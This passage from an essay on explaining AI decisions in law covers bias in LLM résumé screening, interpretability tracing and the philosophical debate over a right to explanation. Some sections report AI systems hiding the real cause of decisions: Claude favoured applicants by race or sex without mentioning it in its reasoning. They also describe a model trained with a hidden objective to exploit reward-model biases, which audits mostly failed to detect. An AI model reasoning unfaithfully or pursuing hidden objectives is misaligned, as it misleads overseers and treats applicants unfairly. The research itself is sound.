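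With simple prompts, the instructions worked and the models showed little bias. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and text from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points. In one model, Mistral Small 24B, the gap grew from 2 points to 11. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. The bias persisted when the researchers removed the diversity statements taken from Meta's careers page, which they had suspected were the cause.

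They examined Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it chose Black and female applicants 10 to 11 points more often. For 63 résumés, changing the applicant's apparent race or sex changed the decision, but Claude did not mention race or sex in its written reasoning for any of them. Most tests of faithfulness use an artificial hint, but here the influence came from a name, which nearly every application contains.

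Karvonen and Marks then edited the internals of four open models:

1. They ran each model on a separate set of invented cases and averaged its internal activity for each group.
2. They took the difference between two groups' averages, after some rescaling, as a direction. A model's position along this direction shows how strongly it registers, for example, an applicant's race.
3. They calculated the midpoint between the two groups.
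4. Whenever the model read a résumé, they moved its activity to that midpoint and left everything else unchanged.

In symbols, if *v* is the model's internal activity, *u* is the direction (with length 1) and *b* is the midpoint, the edited activity is:

*v′* = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) *u*

For example, if white applicants average 2 along the direction for race and Black applicants average 6, then *b* is 4. A résumé at 6 moves down by 2 and a résumé at 2 moves up by 2, so the later stages of the computation receive the same value along this direction for both.

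The edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every case and usually to less than 1. It also worked on résumés that had no names but mentioned an alumni group at Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges. An employer that only deleted names would have left this clue to race in place. As side effects, scores on a test of general knowledge fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points, and the share of applicants accepted in settings without bias changed by up to 1.8 points.

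The simplest part of the study, changing the name on a résumé, would be the most useful to a rejected man whose résumé was among the 63. If Claude rejects his application but accepts it under a woman's name, he has evidence about his own case that he can take to court. A recruiter who reads Claude's reasoning sees no sign that anything is wrong. The internal edit mainly helps developers and regulators who want future applicants treated alike, because it does not reopen past rejections.

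An employer that rents a commercial model cannot make the edit itself because it has no access to the model's internals. The experiment also simplified hiring by covering only two racial groups and two sexes, and by leaving a detailed job description out of most prompts. Karvonen and Marks found where the models represented race and sex but did not trace the steps from there to a rejection, so the models' preference remains unexplained.

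### What researchers could trace by late 2026

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they saw only a small part of the mechanism. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding the results for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human work. Loan files are much longer than these prompts, but even at three hours each, tracing 1,000 loan refusals would take one expert 375 eight-hour days, and perhaps 250 of the applicants would get a satisfying answer.

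The graphs also take as given the results of attention, the process a language model uses to move information between words. In a decision about a customer, they could therefore show that a missed payment led to a refusal, but not why the model used that line of the file rather than the one saying that the customer had since paid.

These figures date from 2025, and automation may since have reduced the work. But in November 2026, Barez, Wu and colleagues still described a gap between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). They consider it unclear whether current methods can deal with the dangerous failures that behavioural tests miss, and they warn that partial or incorrect understanding can create false confidence.

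Agents are even harder to explain mechanistically. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says a full mechanistic understanding of long agent tasks is far beyond current ability, though it predicts progress on narrower targets, such as the circuits that make a model follow harmful instructions. It predicts that companies using agents will comply with explanation laws mainly by reconstructing inputs, actions, approvals and outcomes.

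Better tools may not settle which explanation is right. One feature can split into several narrower ones depending on the researchers' settings, and no principle determines which version is correct. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that a network may have no single true breakdown into parts, just as a biologist can study an animal as organs or as cells. They would judge a breakdown by how well it helps people understand, predict and change the model's behaviour.

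Scientists can use several descriptions of a model at once, but in a legal dispute, a company could choose the breakdown that makes its model look best, much as a lender can choose the comparison in a SHAP explanation. Interventions limit this freedom to some extent. If moving résumés along an internal direction changes who gets an interview, and that direction separates men from women, calling it "communication style" will not help the company much.

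### Whether courts could review a model's real reasoning

Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that interpretability could let courts check, for the first time, whether the stated reasons for a decision are the real ones. When an official refuses a disability benefit, nobody can check this, and she may not know her real reasons herself. Courts therefore require agencies to keep records and give reasons. In Caputo's view, this holds officials to account for what they say they did, and experienced officials learn to write records that survive review whatever their actual reasoning.

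A model's internals, by contrast, are open to inspection. Caputo suggests that an analysis might reveal activity associated with a pretext, or show that a model really considered an alternative proposed by a member of the public. Judges would check that qualified people had done the analysis properly, as they do with scientific evidence, and would not have to interpret the activity themselves. If the methods became reliable, the law could drop some of the paperwork that now substitutes for examining the reasoning. Caputo describes this as speculative and accepts that current techniques give limited insight into large models.

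The addition example supports him. Lindsey and colleagues compared the method Claude said it used with the method it actually used, and found that they differed. A court cannot make that comparison when an accountant says she added by carrying the 1.

The hidden-objective model resembles an official acting on a pretext, but it is a harder test. Its bias features were active in all 100 chats, so a judge who treated that activity as proof of a pretext would have to find one in every answer. To learn whether the features changed a particular decision, she would need to suppress them and run the case again. Even then, a second cause can remain, as the soup answer shows.

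Caputo also hopes that courts could verify that a system relied only on considerations the law allows. Karvonen and Marks came close to this by finding and neutralising the models' use of race and sex. But they detected the bias by changing names and comparing decisions, and a court could order that test without any interpretability research. Researchers have long tested human employers the same way. Human decisions are therefore more open to outside scrutiny than Caputo's contrast suggests, though models are easier to test because an auditor can give one the same file a thousand times without earlier runs affecting later ones.

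*An Uninterpretable Right* (2025) takes the opposite view. It argues that, legally, an explanation should make the causes of a decision understandable and justify it, and that most modern machine-learning systems cannot meaningfully do either. On this account, explanations can help people audit a system but are not a sufficient legal basis for accountability.

The claim about causes seems too strong. A judge can follow the path from Dallas to Texas to Austin without technical training. Discrimination law also involves a causal question, whether an employer would have treated a man differently if he had been a woman, and the résumé study provides the answer for 63 cases.

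In all three experiments, explaining how a model produced an output still does not justify it. Tracing how a model adds 36 + 59 does not show that 95 is correct, which has to be checked with arithmetic. The bias features show what objective the model was pursuing, but people had to decide that exploiting a reward model's biases was a bad objective. After Karvonen and Marks's edit, a model could treat a man and a woman identically and still reject both because of the font on their résumés. An accurate trace would identify the font as the cause, but the employer would still have to justify using it.

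*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) explains that the law requires reasons because they make decisions easier to oversee, and because giving them respects the people affected as rational beings who can respond to an argument. In American administrative law, whether a decision is lawful depends on the reasons given for it. An agency that gives a reason commits itself to defending it. A trace of a model's computation does not create that commitment, so if one showed that the model had cut a patient's care hours because she lives with her daughter, the agency would still have to adopt or disown that reason.

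A model might help test such reasons without anyone examining its internals. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that an AI trained on the relevant case law could check whether a judge's reasoning plausibly follows from the precedents. This would test the written argument, regardless of what caused the judge, or a model, to write it.

Critics also doubt that interpretability can be reliable enough. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* argues that it does not offer a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, though its author used to think it did. The audit results support this doubt, since even with pooled findings, Anthropic's agents missed the planted objective more often than they found it. A court could still act on a positive finding, because experts can confirm it by suppressing the features and watching the behaviour change. They have no such check when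 an audit finds nothing, and Caputo's plan to relax procedures would depend on those clean results.

Even a perfect trace would cover only the reasoning inside the model. Robodebt's formula, for example, did not contain what officials knew about the scheme's legality. Caputo partly allows for this. He calls the ability to understand government a precondition for accountability, and would require agencies to keep a dossier on each AI system's purpose, tests and versions. Agencies would also have to record how they made any value judgments reflected in a system's settings, such as which errors to tolerate. People would have to write that record, and a court could demand it even if nobody had managed to trace the model.

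## The proposed moral right to an explanation and the objections to it

European law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. Philosophers also ask whether institutions would owe people explanations even if no law required it. Kate Vredenburgh (2022) argues in *The Right to Explanation* that they would, and several critics have responded to her.

A job application is one example of where supporters and critics of the right disagree. Several large employers screen warehouse applicants with the same model, which predicts who would stay for at least two years. In a trial, the employers hired everyone to see who would stay, and the model was right about 90% of them, compared with 75% for experienced recruiters. The model rejects an applicant and she asks why, but nobody can work out how it makes its predictions.

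### Vredenburgh's argument

Vredenburgh follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in treating a right as a limit on decision-makers' freedom to act as they like. To justify such a limit, she has to show that it protects an important and widely shared interest from a real threat, that nothing else would protect it as well, and that the cost is tolerable. Her argument has four premises:

1. People have a strong interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to represent their interests to decision-makers, plan around the rules that govern them, and get mistakes corrected.
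2. Opaque decisions threaten this interest.
3. People need explanations to protect it, because other information does not work as well.
4. Institutions can provide these explanations at a tolerable cost.

Vredenburgh considers this interest strong because people live under hierarchical institutions that they cannot avoid. Some members of a hierarchy set rules for others and can penalise them, often while knowing little about them. People can leave a chess club if they dislike its rules, but they cannot opt out of the courts and can hardly do without credit or paid work. She argues that such institutions are legitimate and fair only if people can find out what the rules require of them and challenge mistakes.

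Her example of the threat is a model that Washington, D.C. used to help decide which teachers to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers could not find anyone to explain it. She also applies the argument to human bureaucracies, which can be just as opaque.

The third premise is less obvious, because evidence of wrongdoing might seem to be enough without an explanation. Kyle Behm, the applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected after personality tests, never received an explanation. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, and his father, a retired lawyer, used this to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh considers someone with the same score whose father was not a lawyer. That person probably would not have known that the score was worth challenging. To know that, he would have needed the employer's reasons for thinking the test was relevant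 to the job.

### The kind of explanation she has in mind

| Ability | What the warehouse applicant might ask | What she needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Representation: having a say in the rules | Why do you select people who will stay two years? | The rule and the main reasons for it |
| Agency: planning around the rules | How could I get hired next time? | The rule and what generally helps people meet it |
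| Accountability: getting mistakes and unfairness corrected | Did you treat my application properly? | The rule and why it was right to apply it here |

Vredenburgh uses "accountability" to mean something close to contestability, not accountability in Bovens's sense. Two of her three abilities depend on what she calls normative explanations, a form of justification that gives reasons in favour of a rule or its use. The causal explanations she wants for planning describe what generally leads to an outcome, such as staying in a warehouse job, not how the model reached one decision.

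None of this requires a mechanistic explanation. An institution could keep a complex model and describe it with simpler, roughly accurate rules. Vredenburgh proposes free experts and advocates to help people use those rules. Welfare applicants in Indiana once had similar help from caseworkers, whom they could phone to find out which document was missing.

People can sometimes find a mistake by knowing only the general rules behind a decision. Vredenburgh points out that publicising Robodebt's averaging method helped people correct their debts without details of their own cases. But a lender's general rules would not reveal that an applicant's file contained someone else's missed payments.

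Vredenburgh's answer for the warehouse applicant depends on what is at stake. When an institution imposes serious harms or distributes things people are entitled to, she would rule out a system that gives people no chance to learn how to follow its rules. When it distributes benefits, she allows vaguer explanations, as long as everyone has an equal chance of understanding the criteria. She leaves open how far the right extends to hiring. The applicant's case is stronger than most because several employers share the model, so the applicant cannot simply try a competitor with different criteria. The employers would probably owe the applicant a rough account of the criteria, a defence of the two-year target and some help from an adviser. If nobody can produce even a rough account, the employers have a reason to choose another model.

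### The double-standard objection

Before Vredenburgh's article appeared, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that people who demand explainable AI overestimate how transparent human decisions are. A recruiter could reject the warehouse applicant on a hunch and tell her that other candidates were stronger. If the employers went back to recruiters because recruiters can at least give a reason, they would misjudge 250 of every 1,000 applicants instead of 100.

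Vredenburgh can avoid the charge of a double standard because the right she proposes also covers the recruiter. She thinks the requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict as those for people, partly because she believes explanations of algorithms are easy to produce, though this is doubtful for a model that nobody can interpret.

A better reason to hold the model to a higher standard is that it can affect decisions at many institutions. Lazar (2022) observes in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* that the head of the company behind COMPAS could influence decisions in many American jurisdictions at once, which nobody could previously do outside the proper legislative and judicial processes. A recruiter with a strange prejudice against people from one town affects one employer's applicants, whereas a shared model that has learned the same prejudice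 shuts those people out of several large employers.

This reply justifies stricter rules for widely used systems, whether or not they are automated, so it does not justify singling out automation. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, consider that a mistake in many proposals for a right to explanation.

### Whether institutions can provide the reasons

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, agrees that explanations of automated decisions would be valuable but doubts that people have a right to them. In her example, a mortgage applicant learns that she was refused because she lacks a long-term loan history. The bank might use loan history as a sign of responsible borrowing, or loan history might matter only because it correlates with wealth, which would be less fair. To judge the refusal, the applicant also needs to know why loan history mattered.

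Taylor argues that nobody may be able to identify which factors made a difference when a model is complex. She also doubts that it makes sense to ask a model for reasons, just as it makes no sense to ask a cloud why it rained. If people demanded reasons from the institutions instead, they would be scrutinising those institutions far more closely than anyone ever scrutinised bank managers or actuaries.

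Nobody can say what in the warehouse applicant's application led to her rejection, so the difficulty of identifying the factors is real in her case. But the employers chose to predict how long people stay, and they can explain that choice. Taylor replies that companies often keep such reasons secret. However, a company can disclose its reasons, and a right to explanation would oblige it to.

On the burden of giving explanations, Vredenburgh points to similar existing duties. American lenders must state their principal reasons for refusing credit, and UK employers must give reasons for a dismissal if asked. These laws show that institutions can meet a modest duty. But US lenders need not defend the factors they list, so we can infer little from their duty about how burdensome it would be to give the fuller reasons Taylor describes.

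Taylor would shift attention from reasons to outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich or worsens racial inequality, she thinks that is enough to act on, even if no one can explain how the system works. American fair-lending examiners have worked largely this way. For the warehouse model, an auditor could check whether, among applicants who would have stayed, it rejects more women than men. But if the model's errors are spread evenly, the auditor will find nothing wrong, and the applicant will still not know whether she is one of the 10% it misjudges. Taylor accepts that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes can protect individual autonomy.

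Karlan and Kugelberg argue that the most plausible versions of the right are either superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to get what people want from such a right. Errors in credit files help their case, since people can spot many of them just by seeing their records. Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right.

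Vredenburgh's argument for a right to an explanation can hold even if mistakes are rare. She requires the interest behind the right to be widespread, and people can share an interest in protection against a mistake that happens to few of them. All defendants, for example, have reason to want an appeal court, even though most may never need one. But the burden is harder to defend when mistakes are rare, particularly if an employer has to prepare thousands of explanations to expose one bad decision.

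### Relying on experts

Grote and Paulo's *A Minimalist Account of the Right To Explanation* (2025) starts from a different problem. As Huang and Grote summarise it, most people lack the statistical skill and knowledge of the field needed to interpret an algorithmic explanation correctly. Grote and Paulo would instead have independent institutions establish that models are safe, much as patients rely on others to test their medicines.

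The interviews about illegal renting partly support the objection, but participants who had no use for numerical attributions still asked for plain facts about their cases. The objection is therefore much stronger against technical explanations than against the plain reasons Vredenburgh asks for.

Medicines also differ from the warehouse model because a patient can often notice that a drug is not working, and her doctor can try another, whereas the rejected applicant never gets the chance to show that she would have stayed. An independent institution could confirm the 90% accuracy figure and rule out broad discrimination, which she could not do herself, but this would give her no way to challenge her own rejection. Vredenburgh's free experts offer a compromise in which the applicant decides what to pursue and an expert helps her.

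### Other foundations for a duty to explain

Lazar's argument starts from power instead of self-advocacy. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. In his account, even someone who uses power for good ends should use it within proper limits and have the right to use it, and that right comes from the political community's authorisation. He argues that neither condition can be met if power is used in secret.

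Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 1,000 litter constables at random and keeps no record of the choice. The next day a constable orders you to pick up some litter. Neither of you can show that the town appointed her, so it is doubtful that her order gives you any reason to obey. Lazar concludes that the powerful must be able to explain their decisions to any reasonably competent citizen.

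Lazar argues that decision-makers owe these explanations mainly to the political community, and that they need not write one for every decision if they can provide one on request. He wants the explanations to show which rules a system applies, what evidence it uses, whether small changes to the data would reverse its decisions, and who was responsible for what. The makers of the warehouse model could answer much of this without understanding its internals. They could change applications slightly and see how often the result changes, and they could name whoever chose the two-year target. The applicant might still learn nothing about her own rejection. It is also unclear how far Lazar's argument applies to private hiring, because he exempts some decisions that people have a right to make for themselves.

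Grant, Behrends and Basl, in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, look for a moral foundation beyond transparency and explanation. They are concerned that automated systems can lead decision-makers to deny people due consideration. On this view, the warehouse employers may wrong the applicant even if she never asks a question, because they rejected her without knowing whether anything relevant about her counted. Sending her an explanation afterwards would not fix that, so they would have to change how they consider applications.

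According to Huang and Grote, Dishaw's *The right to justification* (2025) requires the justification of an algorithmic decision to give the reasons for that particular decision. This seems to be the hardest standard for the employers to meet. A model's 90% accuracy is a reason to use it, but that figure applies equally to the applicants it misjudges, so it does not give the reasons for any particular decision.

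Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) also put justification first in *All you need is…. justification*. They argue that people can plan around and challenge a justifiable decision better than a merely transparent one. If the job requires a forklift licence and the applicant has none, the employers can justify rejecting her regardless of how the model reached its prediction. She can check that reason and dispute it. But an employer could also find a respectable reason for a rejection that really depended on her race, so someone would still have to test the model for discrimination.

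Another option is to limit the model to a supporting role. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) argues against systems that largely replace human decision-making and leave people to check the outputs, but accepts opaque systems in such roles if people can still explain the decisions. The employers could have recruiters decide and use the model only to pick out rejected applications for a second look. The recruiter would then owe the applicant his own reasons for the decision. This might lose some of the model's accuracy advantage, and the recruiter's stated reasons might not be his real ones.

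### An explanation owed to a person and an accountable institution

Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, observed that the debate had focused mainly on explanations to the people affected. Whether institutions owe people these explanations is a separate question from whether the explanations make institutions accountable.

Suppose Vredenburgh is right and the warehouse employers do everything she asks. They tell the applicant roughly how the model treats gaps in employment, defend the two-year target and provide an adviser. The applicant thinks the target is unfair to people who look after sick relatives, but nobody she can reach has the power to change it or reverse her rejection. The employers have given her the explanation they owed, but they have not answered to any forum. Vredenburgh accepts that someone cannot use an explanation to overturn a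 benefit refusal without an appeals process. She adds that an appeals process is of little use to people who cannot tell whether they should appeal.

Some explanations may draw attention away from the institution. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk imagines a child protection system that tells parents what they must change to keep their child, such as moving home or getting mental health treatment. This advice gives the parents a way to keep their child, but it also gives the state power over their lives without anyone having to defend the system's standards. It implies, too, that the problem lies with the parents.

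Even if Karlan and Kugelberg are right and the applicant has no claim to an explanation, a regulator could still obtain the trial data, find that the model wrongly rejects carers more often than others, and order the employers to stop using it. That would hold the employers accountable even if no applicant ever received an explanation. Lazar's argument also allows for accountability without an individual complaint. When an institution reaches the right decision without proper authority, the public has a complaint even though the person affected may not.

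Pamuk proposes that governments give the public what she calls system-level justifications. Officials would defend the purpose of a system, the measure it optimises and its effects on different groups, using standards that citizens can debate. If the same were asked of the employers using the warehouse model, they would have to defend the choice to select for long stays and its effect on carers, which they could do without interpreting the model. But Pamuk is writing about governments, whose officials answer to voters. For private employers, legislators would have to give a regulator or court the power to demand such a justification and to act if it was inadequate.
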